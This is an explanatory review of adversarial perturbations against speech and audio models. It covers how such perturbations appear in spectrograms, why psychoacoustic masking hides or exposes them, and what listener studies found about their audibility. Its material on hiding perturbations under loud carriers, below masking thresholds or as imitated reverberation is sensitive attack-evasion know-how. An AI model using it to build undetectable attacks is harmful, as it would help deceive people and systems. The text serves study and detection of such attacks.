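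Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, compared spectrograms of the sentence "I don't know you from Adam" before and after an attack with Carlini and Wagner's method. They subtracted one spectrogram from the other frame by frame, averaged the size of the difference, and compared this average with the spectrum of the speech. The speech had much less energy at high frequencies, so the change was more prominent there relative to the speech.

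To test whether this was generally true, they trained neural networks to detect attacks from different summaries of the spectrum. The usual summary follows the mel scale, which has its fine detail at low frequencies. Turning the scale upside down moves that detail to high frequencies. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Mel scale | Inverted mel scale |
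|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Gradient-based | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Gradient-based | Gradient-free | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Gradient-free | Gradient-based | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The inverted scale did better each time. The largest gain came when a detector trained on the gradient-based attack was tested on one that searches by trial and error. The high-frequency traces therefore carry over between attacks to some extent, but the weak result in the last row shows that they are not the same.

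### Energy in pauses

A perturbation is easiest to see in a pause, where there is little or no original audio to cover it. In a recording that fades to digital silence, the silent samples are exactly zero and that part of the spectrogram is black, so any additive change there appears on its own.

Hiding the perturbation under the speech doesn't solve this problem. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues explain on the Interactive Audio Lab's demonstration page, *Audio adversarial examples with adaptive filtering*, that the additive attack shown there relies on louder sounds to mask its noise. The silent end of a recording has no louder sound, so the noise there isn't hidden. They add that the noise is often audible elsewhere too, but recommend headphones because both this attack and their own are relatively inconspicuous.

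*TransferBreaker* has the most detailed measurements of a quiet, even hiss. The attack limits every sample so that the SNR stays at 27 dB or higher, so the perturbation has at most about 1/500 of the speech's energy. In the earlier worked example, speech had a level of 0.1 and the background in a pause 0.001. A perturbation at an SNR of 27 dB has a level of about 0.0045, which would raise the floor in the pause by 13 dB and leave a loud vowel looking the same.

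In about four hours of Polish speech, the standard deviation of the perturbation's energy per frame was 5% of the mean. For Gaussian white noise in frames of 512 samples, it would be about 6%. The perturbation was therefore about as steady as hiss, so its haze in the spectrogram should have nearly the same brightness over time.

Two further scores estimate what the hiss does to the speech:

- STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates how well people could understand the words. It compares how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls in the original and in the altered version. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the attacked speech scored 0.97.
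- PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) aligns the two recordings, compares them using a model of hearing and predicts a quality rating between about −0.5 and 4.5. The attacked speech scored 3.0, which the researchers describe as fair to good.

The STOI and PESQ scores are consistent with each other. STOI leaves out silent frames and ignores frequencies above about 5 kHz, so it largely misses the places where the perturbation is most exposed. PESQ takes pauses into account, and the researchers attribute its lower score mainly to the hiss between words, which they describe as faintly audible but unobtrusive.

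Nielsen and Tan also found that attacks were easier to detect in pauses than in speech. They split recordings attacked with the gradient-based method into passages with and without speech, and trained a detector on each kind. With the mel scale, the detectors scored 0.97 on passages without speech and 0.83 on speech. With the inverted scale, the scores were 0.99 and 0.94.

A busy carrier has fewer of these quiet places. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that attacks hidden in music usually scored better on sound quality than attacks hidden in speech. They suggest that loud melodies help mask the perturbation, while the silent stretches in speech expose it. Nielsen and Tan mixed their example sentence with babble, the sound of many people talking, at an SNR of 10 dB. The babble filled the dark areas in both spectrograms and made the attack much harder to pick out.

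### Horizontal lines

A fixed-frequency tone forms a level line that continues through pauses and consonants. The harmonics of a voice also form roughly horizontal lines, but they rise and fall with intonation and stop when the voice stops. A held musical note can look like the tone for a while, but it ends when the player stops.

Even a weak tone draws a clear line, because all its energy falls into a few frequency bins. Suppose a tone and a flat noise have the same total power P, and the spectrogram uses a 512-point transform at 16 kHz. Each window then lasts 32 milliseconds, and each bin is about 31 Hz wide. For a Hann window, a common choice of the fading factor w[n], the values add up to N/2 and their squares to 3N/8. If the tone lies at the centre of a bin, the values in that bin are:

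tone: |Δ|² = (P/2) · (N/2)² = P · N²/8

noise, on average: |Δ|² = P · 3N/8

When a tone and the noise have equal total power, the tone's power in its bin is N/3 times the noise's, or about 171 times (22 dB) for N = 512. A tone midway between two bins loses about 1.4 dB. A tone with a tenth of the noise's power would still stand 12 dB above the noise in its bin. It would also stay at the same frequency in every frame, whereas the bright specks in noise come and go.

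A steady harmonic in a voice has the same 22 dB advantage, so the same arithmetic shows how loud a hiss has to be to hide it. At an SNR of s decibels, flat noise hides only the harmonics that are more than about s + 22 dB weaker than the speech as a whole. That threshold is 49 dB at an SNR of 27 dB, and 36 dB at an SNR of 14 dB. The additive attacks in *AdvReverb* had average SNRs as low as 3.8 dB, where the threshold is about 26 dB. Real voices glide in pitch, which reduces the advantage, but a perturbation still has to be loud to hide most of the harmonics.

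The known pictures of steady lines come from other kinds of sound. *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018) introduced WaveGAN, a sound generator. "Adversarial" in the title refers to training two networks against each other, not to an attack. The researchers gave the network random weights 1,000 times, sent a single impulse into its first convolutional layer each time, and averaged the resulting spectra. They found sharp peaks at multiples of each layer's sampling rate, such as 250 Hz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz, and described the sound as an abrasive tone. Pons and colleagues found similar lines in two other untrained generators.

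Some attacks contain steady tones by design. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025) describes an attack on a system that locates a drone by sound. A fixed loudspeaker plays a mixture of sine waves at frequencies the attacker picked, and the optimisation adjusts only their strengths. The spectrogram of such a signal must consist of horizontal lines, so it does not show whether an optimiser free to change every sample would produce them.

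Accounts of freely optimised perturbations describe broadband noise and irregular artefacts rather than lines. *TransferBreaker* states that its procedure avoids narrow-band distortion, which counts against lines in its spectrograms. However, the steadiness score it reports can't confirm this, because a pure tone also has nearly the same energy in every frame. The published spectrograms are mainly evidence against strong tones, because with a 512-point window, a tone with less than about 1/171 of the hiss's power would not rise above the average noise in its frequency bin.

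### What the display can hide or exaggerate

The 22 dB figure depends on the window's length. Each doubling raises a steady tone by 3 dB relative to flat noise, as long as the tone lasts for the whole window.

| Window length at 16 kHz | Duration | Bin width | Tone above noise of equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 samples | 8 ms | 125 Hz | 16 dB |
| 512 samples | 32 ms | 31 Hz | 22 dB |
| 2,048 samples | 128 ms | 8 Hz | 28 dB |
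| 8,192 samples | 512 ms | 2 Hz | 34 dB |

A short window can hide a weak tone. It can also make a narrow band of noise look like a tone, because even a pure tone appears about 60 Hz wide with a 512-point Hann window. Using longer windows helps tell them apart. The line from a steady tone keeps getting thinner and brighter, while a band of noise stops narrowing once the bins are finer than the band.

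The colour scale matters just as much. Most programs assign the brightest colour to the strongest point and show everything below some limit as black. If one harmonic of a vowel has half the speech's average power, and a flat hiss is added at an SNR of 27 dB, the hiss lies about 46 dB below that harmonic, by the same calculation as before. A display with a range of 40 dB would show almost none of the hiss, while one with a range of 80 dB would show it as haze across the whole picture. Two pictures are comparable only if they use the same fixed scale, because if the software adjusts the brightness of each one separately, the noise floor may seem to change when it hasn't.

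The frequency axis can also make a trace harder to see. On a mel axis, the range from 4 to 8 kHz takes up only about a quarter of the picture's height, compared with half on a linear axis, so patches at high frequencies look smaller.

An attack can leave the spectrogram looking clean. In the *AdvReverb* comparison, a perturbation hidden by masking did so, but visible artefacts returned when the researchers adapted it to survive a filter that removes inaudible sound. Liao and colleagues avoid additive noise by changing features of the speech and rebuilding the waveform from them. In one example, the mel spectrograms before and after the attack had a correlation of 0.97, and the main energy regions and the pitch curve stayed in place.

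An odd picture doesn't prove an attack either. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) shows a published attack sample opened in Audacity, a free audio editor. The researchers point out that this check takes no special skill, but that the saturated sound it reveals is not necessarily a sign of an attack.

A spectrogram can also show changes that people can't hear, and it doesn't show the playback volume. If speech is played at a normal conversational level, about 60 dB, a hiss 60 dB weaker is close to the limit of hearing and well below the background noise in most rooms. A spectrogram with a display range of 100 dB would still show the hiss clearly.

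When an attacker edits the spectrogram itself, even small changes can be audible once it is converted back into sound. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) made small adversarial changes to spectrograms of music, converted them back into sound and played listeners pairs of original and altered clips in random order. On average, listeners noticed a difference in all the pairs. Some of the difference may have come from the conversion, which for one type of spectrogram lowered the signal-to-noise ratio to about 9 dB on its own.

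## Why does the ear pick out hiss and steady tones?

Whether people hear a perturbation depends on how strong it is when it reaches the ear, and on which other sounds arrive at about the same time and at nearby frequencies. Researchers have measured these effects since the 1930s, mostly with simple tones and bands of noise. For adversarial perturbations, their results suggest by inference that a hiss is easiest to hear in pauses and at high frequencies, and that a steady tone can stand out with far less energy than the hiss around it.

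### The threshold of hearing

Sound pressure level measures the strength of a sound in decibels, where 0 dB is close to the quietest tone an average person can hear in silence. This absolute threshold varies with frequency. Ecma International's *Psychoacoustic metrics for ITT equipment* (2024), a standard for judging tones in the noise of computers and similar machines, includes a formula for the level that only the most sensitive 1% of people with normal hearing can detect. The formula gives about 17 dB at 100 Hz, −7 dB at 1 kHz, −16 dB at 4 kHz and −1 dB at 8 kHz. The ear is therefore most sensitive near 4 kHz, where a vowel often has little energy but a flat hiss has as much as at any other frequency.

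Playback volume also affects whether a perturbation exceeds the absolute threshold of hearing. Turning up quiet speech turns up the hiss by the same amount, so hiss that is inaudible at low volume may become audible at a higher one.

### Auditory filters

The inner ear sorts sounds by frequency. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000), a review of audio compression, describes how a sound sends a wave along the basilar membrane, a strip inside the coiled cochlea. The wave peaks at a place that depends on the sound's frequency, and the nerve cells there respond mainly to frequencies close to that frequency. The ear therefore acts like a bank of overlapping filters, and the width of each filter is its critical band.

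Researchers can measure this width by widening a band of noise while keeping its total level the same. The loudness stays constant until the noise is wider than one critical band, and then it grows. A perturbation therefore sounds louder when its energy covers the whole spectrum than when the same energy sits in one narrow band.

Critical bands are about 100 Hz wide up to 500 Hz, and about a fifth of the centre frequency above that. A newer measure, the equivalent rectangular bandwidth (ERB), is the width of an ideal rectangular filter that would let through as much noise as the real one. For a frequency of F kilohertz, a common approximation is

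ERB = 24.7 · (4.37F + 1) hertz

which gives 133 Hz at 1 kHz and 456 Hz at 4 kHz. Ecma International's formula for the critical band gives a slightly larger 162 Hz at 1 kHz.

### Noise hides tones better than tones hide noise

Masking is strongest between sounds that share an auditory filter. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias cite, a 90 Hz wide band of noise at 80 dB could hide a tone of up to 76 dB at its centre. In most studies, the loudest tone that noise could hide was within 5 dB of the noise's level. A tone hides noise much less effectively. A 1 kHz tone at 80 dB could hide a band of noise only up to 56 dB, which is 24 dB below the tone. In other measurements, this gap ranges from 21 to 28 dB.

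This 20 dB asymmetry makes hiss harder to hide in a voice, because a voice's harmonics are close to pure tones. A harmonic masks the hiss in its auditory filter only if the hiss is more than 20 dB weaker.

Listeners detect noise added to a steady tone more easily than a tone added to noise, possibly because a steady tone has a constant strength. Adding noise 24 dB weaker than the tone makes that strength waver by roughly half a decibel, which listeners can notice. Noise already fluctuates strongly, so adding a tone to it makes less difference. Goldstein and Hall (1995), in *Peak detection for auditory sound discrimination*, simulated a listener who compares the peaks in the output of an auditory filter, and the simulated listener also detected noise added to a tone more easily.

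Krumbholz, Patterson and Nobbe (2001) found evidence in *Asymmetry of masking between noise and iterated rippled noise* that regular timing matters too. Iterated rippled noise is noise with delayed copies of itself added, which gives it a pitch. Ordinary noise masked iterated rippled noise much better than the reverse, even when both covered the same frequencies. The researchers concluded that the auditory system also analyses the time intervals in a sound, an explanation compatible with the previous one.

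A noisy consonant such as /s/ should hide a hiss better than a vowel does, though the measurements are harder to interpret. Painter and Spanias cite a study in which noise just masked other noise that was nearly 26 dB weaker, but they warn that the result depends on how the two waveforms line up. Added noise that is exactly in step with the original raises the overall level by 0.4 dB when it is 26 dB weaker, while unrelated noise raises it by the same amount when it is only 10 dB weaker. If listeners go by the overall level, and the perturbation is unrelated to the consonant, the 10 dB figure applies.

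### The gaps in speech

A voice puts little energy into many auditory filters. If someone speaks at a pitch of 200 Hz, the harmonics lie at 200, 400, 600 Hz and so on. The ERB stays below 200 Hz up to about 1.6 kHz, so filters between the harmonics in that range receive less of the voice. The harmonics are also strongest near the formants, the broad frequency regions that the vocal tract amplifies, and usually much weaker at high frequencies.

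Masking spreads to neighbouring filters but weakens quickly. Audio compression often approximates this as a drop of about 25 dB per critical band towards lower frequencies and 10 dB per band towards higher ones. A harmonic at 1 kHz therefore masks almost nothing at 4 kHz, about nine critical bands higher.

If speech plays at 60 dB, the flat hiss from the earlier example, with an SNR of 14 dB, has a total level of 46 dB. It reaches 28 dB in the auditory filter at 1 kHz and 34 dB in the wider filter at 4 kHz. By the 24 dB rule, the speech would need to reach 52 dB in the first filter and 58 dB in the second to hide the hiss. The strongest harmonics may reach 52 dB near 1 kHz, but 58 dB at 4 kHz would take nearly two-thirds of the speech's average power, and no ordinary vowel has that much there. People should therefore hear this hiss even while somebody is speaking.

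A sound can also mask another that comes shortly before or after it, so speech hides hiss only briefly during a pause. Painter and Spanias estimate that masking lasts only 1 to 2 milliseconds before a sound, and 50 to 300 milliseconds after it, depending on how strong and long the sound was. *PsyAcoustX*, a paper on software for hearing experiments, attributes the longer effect to the inner ear, which takes time to recover and may keep ringing. A hiss can stay hidden for a moment after a word ends, but in a longer pause it becomes audible and stays audible almost until the next word begins.

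People are also good at listening in such gaps. *The importance of temporal fine structure for the intelligibility of speech* (2011) describes it as well established that people can follow speech by listening in the quiet moments of a fluctuating background. In an attacked recording, the voice is instead the fluctuating background, and the hiss fills its gaps.

At an SNR of 27 dB, the filter at 4 kHz still receives about 21 dB of hiss. That is well above the threshold of hearing, but noise in the listener's room could cover it. This estimate is consistent with the faintly audible hiss between words in *TransferBreaker*.

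All these levels are estimates. The 24 dB figure comes from a single tone and a single band of noise, whereas a real vowel has many harmonics that change all the time. Painter and Spanias report that masking also depends on which of the two sounds has the wider bandwidth.

### How far a steady tone stands out

A steady tone stands out to the ear for the same reason as in a spectrogram, with auditory filters in place of frequency bins. With a bandwidth of 8 kHz, the filter at 1 kHz receives only 133/8,000 of the hiss, or about 1/60. If a 1 kHz tone and the hiss have the same total power, the tone is therefore 60 times as strong as the noise in its filter:

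10 · log₁₀(8,000/133) ≈ 18 dB

According to Ecma International, people can just hear a tone when it is about 4 dB weaker than the noise in its critical band, or 2 to 6 dB weaker depending on frequency. The standard also defines when a tone is "prominent", using two measures. The tone-to-noise ratio compares the tone with the noise in the same critical band, and a tone at 1 kHz or above is prominent if this ratio is at least 8 dB. The prominence ratio compares the whole critical band, including the tone, with the average of the bands on either side, and its limit is 9 dB for the same frequencies. Both limits are higher below 1 kHz. The two limits nearly agree in flat noise, where a prominence ratio of 9 dB requires a tone about 8.4 dB stronger than the noise in its band. International and American standards use the same two measures, according to a technical report from Ecma International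 (2019).

The table applies these limits to a tone in flat hiss. It uses the standard's critical bands, which lower the figure at 1 kHz from 18 to 17 dB. The strides of wav2vec 2.0 might produce a tone at 1,600 or 3,200 Hz, among other frequencies, and 6,400 Hz is a multiple of both.

| Tone | Critical band | Tone of equal power, above the noise in its band | Power needed to be just audible, as a share of the hiss | Power needed to be prominent, as a share of the hiss |
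|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 162 Hz | 17 dB | 0.8% | 13% |
| 1,600 Hz | 239 Hz | 15 dB | 1.2% | 19% |
| 3,200 Hz | 518 Hz | 12 dB | 2.6% | 41% |
| 6,400 Hz | 1,265 Hz | 8 dB | 6% | 100% |

A tone at 1 kHz is audible with less than a hundredth of the hiss's power. A tone at 6.4 kHz needs about eight times as much power as the 1 kHz tone because the critical band is wider there. These numbers change a little for real perturbations. The hiss that Chen, Kim and colleagues measured on Qwen2-Audio had 1.5 times as much energy around 1.2 to 1.7 kHz as a flat hiss, so a tone at 1.6 kHz would need about 1.5 times the share in the table.

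The limits also help us interpret the lack of horizontal lines in published spectrograms. With a 512-point window, a 1 kHz tone that just counts as prominent would stand about 13 dB above the noise in its frequency bin, which makes a clear line if the display shows the hiss at all. A tone that is only just audible would stand about 1 dB above the noise and be easy to miss. The spectrograms are therefore evidence against prominent tones, but listeners could still hear a faint tone that isn't visible in them.

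Duration also matters. Taghipour, Jaikumar and Edler report in *A Psychoacoustic Model with Partial Spectral Flatness Measure for Tonality Estimation* (2014) that people need between 3 and 30 milliseconds to tell a short tone from a narrow band of noise, for frequencies up to 2.7 kHz. A tone that lasts for a whole spoken sentence gives them far more time.

Ecma International's limits come from research on steady machine noise. In a voice recording, speech can mask a tone some of the time, and a listener who is following the words may ignore it. A tone that is prominent by Ecma's definition is clearly audible but not necessarily conspicuous.

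### Why the perturbation sounds separate from the voice

Adding a perturbation to speech produces a single waveform, yet people can hear it as two sounds. *Masking a Tone by Noise*, a demonstration on the hearing-science site Auditory Neuroscience, describes the same effect for a tone in white noise, which listeners hear as two "objects" playing at once. The auditory system tends to treat components as one sound if they start and stop together, or if their frequencies are multiples of the same frequency. Researchers call this auditory grouping.

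Small differences in timing can stop the ear from grouping sounds together. *Coherence Masking Protection in Brief Noise Complexes* found that listeners could identify a fainter target sound when a second sound started and stopped with it. The benefit disappeared when the second sound began slightly earlier and ended slightly later. Earlier experiments with vowels gave the same result. Timing differences can also keep a faint sound from being masked. *Weighting of Spatial and Spectro-Temporal Cues for Auditory Scene Analysis* found that, with one type of masker, listeners could hear a signal at 600 or 4,000 Hz at a level only slightly higher than they needed in silence, as long as the masker and the signal started at different times.

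An unconstrained perturbation usually runs from the start of the file, before anybody speaks, until after the last word, so its timing gives listeners little reason to group it with the voice. A fixed-frequency tone also doesn't follow the voice's changes in pitch. A tone at 1,600 Hz coincides with the eighth harmonic of a voice at 200 Hz, but when the voice rises to 210 Hz, that harmonic moves to 1,680 Hz and the tone stays at 1,600 Hz.

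Listeners use the same cues to separate a recording's ordinary background hiss from the voice, so these cues don't make a perturbation suspicious. A tone that comes and goes with the words might be harder to separate from them, though there seems to be no experiment on how listeners group adversarial sounds with their carrier.

### One amplitude cap, two recordings

An amplitude bound does not account for how much of a perturbation the carrier can mask. Suppose somebody adds a flat hiss with an RMS level of 0.002 separately to loud music with a level of 0.2 and to quiet speech with a level of 0.02. At a volume where the music plays at 75 dB, the hiss has a total level of 35 dB. Its level is 17 dB in the auditory filter at 1 kHz and 23 dB in the filter at 4 kHz.

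Under the 24 dB rule, music must reach 41 dB in the first filter and 47 dB in the second to hide that much hiss. A dense, loud arrangement can be loud enough across the spectrum to make the hiss inaudible. At the same volume setting, the speech plays at 55 dB, and during its pauses only background noise in the recording and the room can cover the hiss. Turning the speech up to match the loudness of the music also raises the hiss by 20 dB, to 43 dB in the 4 kHz filter.

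*Beyond Lp clipping* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) criticises amplitude bounds on these grounds, and adds that clipping distorts a waveform and can create unpleasant harmonics. It instead limits changes using masking thresholds that vary through the recording, with a separate allowance for pauses. It treats every masking sound as a tone, a cautious choice because tones mask less other sound than noise does. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2019) had already presented an attack built around masking thresholds from MP3 compression.

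Clipping a perturbation to a low enough cap keeps it below the absolute threshold of hearing at a given volume, if the attack still works at that level. With a higher cap, whether it can be heard depends on the carrier from moment to moment. Abdullah and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that clipping always leaves more audible distortion than a method that takes hearing into account.

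## How often do listeners notice?

How often listeners notice an attack depends largely on how the attacker limited the perturbation. When the only limit was an amplitude bound or an energy penalty, listeners in one test told attacked recordings from clean ones with an error rate of 6 to 7%. When the attackers kept the perturbation far below the masking thresholds, listeners in another test did only slightly better than guessing. Both groups knew that some clips were attacked, so neither result shows how often an unsuspecting person would notice.

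### What the questions measure

A same-or-different test measures whether people can hear any change at all. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) reports a test in which 35 people judged 30 pairs of clips, with unlimited replays. Twenty-one pairs combined a recording with its attacked version, and nine contained the same clip twice. Someone who always answered "different" would score 100% without the identical pairs and 70% with them, so the researchers also have to count false alarms, where a listener answers "different" to an identical pair.

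Outside a laboratory, people rarely have the original audio for comparison. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers heard single clips and decided whether each one was clean or contained "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations". This task is closer to everyday listening, but the answers don't distinguish ordinary noise from tampering. The online player also showed each clip's waveform, so participants could have judged partly by eye.

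The survey in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) came closer to measuring whether people notice an attack. For each of six attacked clips, 25 people first said whether they had heard anything abnormal. The researchers then told them that the clip contained a voice, asked for any words they could make out, and offered eight phrases to choose from. For five of the clips, only one or two people picked the right phrase, fewer than the three or so expected from random guessing. The researchers concluded that the clips "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable. The phrase test supports the claim that the clips sound like noise, but not that they are hard to notice, because people can hear a noise clearly without finding any words in it.

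### Thirty volunteers and four kinds of attack

For *AdvReverb*, Chen and colleagues tested amplitude-bounded and energy-penalised perturbations on 15 men and 15 women aged 18 to 48, including graduate students and academic staff, none of whom had hearing problems. The volunteers listened to a loudspeaker half a metre away, as a bystander would, and to a laptop through earphones, as somebody checking recordings might. After hearing a few original clips as a reminder, each volunteer rated 96 clips, with originals and attacked versions in random order. They scored each clip from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be a noisy adversarial example rather than a clean recording.

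Researchers convert such ratings into an error rate by picking a cutoff and labeling every clip rated above it an attack. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The listener equal error rate is the error rate at the cutoff where false alarms and misses are equally common. A rate of 0 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Limit on the attack | Clips used for comparison | Listener equal error rate |
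|---|---|---|
| Amplitude bound | Originals | 0.07 |
| Energy penalty | Originals | 0.06 |
| Masking thresholds | Originals | 0.28 |
| Masking thresholds, adapted to survive a filter | Originals | 0.07 |
| Imitation of reverberation | Recordings with natural reverberation | 0.37 |
| Imitation of reverberation, adapted to survive a filter | Recordings with natural reverberation | 0.22 |

Masking made detection much harder, but the advantage disappeared once the attack had to survive the filter that removes inaudible sound.

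The last two rows come from a different comparison than the first four. Chen and colleagues compared their reverberation-like attack with recordings that had natural echoes. The result shows that people struggle to tell an adversarial echo from an ordinary one, but not that they would miss the echo if they compared the clip with the original recording. The paper's list of contributions gives a single error rate of 0.33 for this attack, which matches neither rate in its results.

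The rating scale also combined judgements of whether the clip was noisy and whether it was an attack. The originals had no added noise, so a volunteer who heard a hiss had good reason to give a high rating, even if the same hiss would have seemed normal on a phone call. The low error rates are strong evidence that people could hear these perturbations, but much weaker evidence that anybody would find them suspicious.

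### Success costs sound quality

Attackers could make the perturbation quieter to avoid detection, but then the attack often fails. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on three systems: BC-ResNet, which spots keywords; ECAPA-TDNN, which identifies speakers; and wav2vec 2.0, which transcribes speech. They attacked each system under an amplitude bound, an energy penalty and a masking limit, and gradually loosened each constraint.

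In all nine combinations, the share of attacks that produced the chosen output rose to nearly 100% while sound quality fell. The researchers measured quality with SNR, PESQ and mel cepstral distortion, which compares the overall shapes of two spectra. The keyword spotter was the easiest system to fool and the transcriber the hardest. To succeed at least 95% of the time, the attacks needed average SNRs between 3.8 and 29.8 dB, depending on the system and the limit. At 3.8 dB, the perturbation has about 40% of the power of the speech.

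The volunteers did not rate clips at each point of the trade-off, so the curves show changes in computed scores, not in detection. The amplitude bound gave the best quality scores against the keyword spotter, and the energy penalty did better against the other two systems, but volunteers detected the two kinds of attack almost equally well on average.

The three systems date from 2020 and 2021, and fooling a current model might take a louder or quieter perturbation. The listening results are less likely to become outdated because human hearing has not changed. A hiss with the same level and spectrum, added to the same recording, should be as easy to hear now as it was then.

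### A test with results close to chance

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* They attacked programs that remove background noise from speech and made them output gibberish. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took an ABX test, in which a listener typically hears two different clips, A and B, then a third, X, and decides which one X matches. The participants all judged the same 12 pairs and were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

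The researchers constrained this attack tightly, keeping the perturbation at least 16 dB below the masking thresholds, or at most a fortieth of the power that those thresholds allow. The clips also contained reverberation and some background noise, which can help hide a perturbation. The attack was also relatively easy because it only had to ruin the output, not produce a chosen sentence. Schwarzer and colleagues note that earlier masked attacks on speech recognisers, which aimed for chosen sentences, could still be audible.

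Despite these limits, a perturbation that people barely detect can be very effective against some models. In a separate task, the participants transcribed attacked recordings reasonably well before the noise-removal program processed them, but got almost no words right afterwards.

The uncertainty around 59% is wide. Fifteen people each judged 12 pairs, and about 106 of their 180 answers were correct. The answers are not independent, because some people hear better than others and some pairs are easier than others. If they were independent, the result would be significantly better than guessing. To account for both kinds of variation, the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants and the pairs, which gave a lower 95% bound of 47.8%. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, the upper bound is about 70%. The data are therefore compatible both with guessing and with listeners hearing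 the attack fairly often.

Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less cautious statistical test might have found a significant result. They also report substantial differences between participants and between clips. The test shows that the attacks were difficult to detect, but these data don't fully support the conclusion that they are "generally imperceptible" even to experts.

An ABX accuracy also can't be compared directly with an equal error rate. A standard model of perception helps to convert one into the other. Suppose every clip gives the listener an impression of noisiness that varies from clip to clip along a bell curve, and an attack shifts this curve by d standard deviations. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then:

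equal error rate = Φ(−d/2)

ABX accuracy = Φ(d/√2) · Φ(d/2) + Φ(−d/√2) · Φ(−d/2)

The second formula has two parts because the listener must judge both which of A and B is noisier and whether X is noisy. The answer is right if both judgements are right or both are wrong. The table applies the formulas to three of the error rates from *AdvReverb*. The last column is for a simpler task, in which listeners hear an original and an attacked clip and pick the attacked one.

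| Equal error rate | Shift d | Expected ABX accuracy | Expected accuracy at picking the attacked clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (amplitude bound) | 3.0 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.28 (masking) | 1.2 | 63% | 80% |
| 0.37 (imitated reverberation) | 0.7 | 55% | 68% |

In a standard ABX test, the masked attack from *AdvReverb* would score about 63%, close to the 59% that Schwarzer and colleagues measured. The two studies may therefore disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. However, Schwarzer and colleagues also describe a correct answer as picking out the attacked clip in a pair. If their participants did that simpler task, 59% would mean that the attack was much harder to hear than the masked one in *AdvReverb*. Whichever task they did, participants should have answered correctly more than 90% of the time for an amplitude-bounded attack like the one in *AdvReverb*.

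The conversion is approximate. Listeners who compare two clips side by side may hear smaller differences than listeners who rate single clips, and averaging over people with different abilities also changes the conversion.

### Hearing noise without suspecting an attack

Some studies suggest that people often hear a perturbation without finding it strange. In *SirenAttack* (2019), workers recruited online listened to 20 normal and 20 attacked recordings of one-word commands. They recognised 93.5% of the normal recordings and 92% of the attacked ones, and nobody heard the word the attack was meant to produce. But 38.5% of participants called the attacked recordings a little noisy, and another 10.5% called them noisy. Only 4.5% and 2.5% of participants, respectively, thought the noise came from the recordings themselves.

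The researchers concluded that the attack was stealthy. The results support this in the sense that few listeners blamed the recording, but they don't show that few heard noise. Participants who heard noise may have blamed their headphones or surroundings, especially since the researchers could not control the equipment.

Gong and Poellabauer (2018), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, included an important comparison that many other tests lack. They attacked systems that recognise a speaker's gender, emotion or identity, with an amplitude bound equal to 2% of the full range of sample values. Ten people then judged three kinds of clips, five of each:

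- speech with the adversarial perturbation
- speech with random white noise of an equivalent level
- speech rebuilt from a compressed set of features, with no attack added

The listeners judged all the attacked clips and all the clips with white noise to be natural speech, but only 6% of the rebuilt clips. They also recognised the speaker's emotion in every attacked clip and the speaker's gender in 98% of them.

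The white-noise clips make the result easier to interpret, because listeners could hear a hiss behind a voice and still call the voice natural. Their answers therefore don't show whether they heard the hiss. Gong and Poellabauer write that the perturbation sounds like "normal" noise. If that is true more generally, a listener who hears the noise has no reason to suspect an attack.

In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked speech tokenizers, which convert speech into the units that a language model processes. Twenty volunteers compared attacked clips with the originals and rated their audio quality from 0 to 5. The new attack scored 3.01 (95% confidence interval 2.73 to 3.29). Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work to treat scores above 3 as acceptable, but the interval also includes scores below 3.

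Zhang and colleagues' attack limited the perturbation's amplitude and penalized both its energy and any excess over the masking thresholds, so it was more restricted than a plain waveform perturbation. Even so, they say they aim to keep the audio usable and do not claim "true imperceptibility". They compare the noise to that of a typical café or street. Volunteers gave the attack 4.32 out of 5 for keeping the words clear and 3.87 for preserving the speaker's voice.

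These ratings come from only four utterances. Zhang and colleagues also report no rating for an original compared with itself, so part of the gap between 3.01 and 5 could be due to volunteers' caution about giving a 5, even to a clip with no added noise.

### Why quality scores and listeners disagree

SNR measures how much two waveforms differ, and they can differ greatly but still sound alike. If software flips the sign of every sample in a recording, the difference has four times the power of the original and the SNR is −6 dB, although the recording sounds the same. Turning the volume down by 1 dB, which few people would notice, gives an SNR of about 19 dB. A hiss at the same SNR could be plainly audible in a pause.

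In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) measured the disagreement on a large scale. They altered ten-second music clips in six ways and recruited 200 volunteers, 50 with a background in music. At least five volunteers rated each of 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a second test, volunteers heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original.

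The researchers then compared the volunteers' rankings of the clips with the rankings given by various scores. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. SNR had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings and 0.26 with the choices between two versions. PEMO-Q, a score based on a model of hearing, reached 0.31 with the choices. The best existing score, which compares the internal representations of a music model, reached 0.35 with the ratings and 0.44 with the choices. A model the researchers trained for this purpose reached 0.65.

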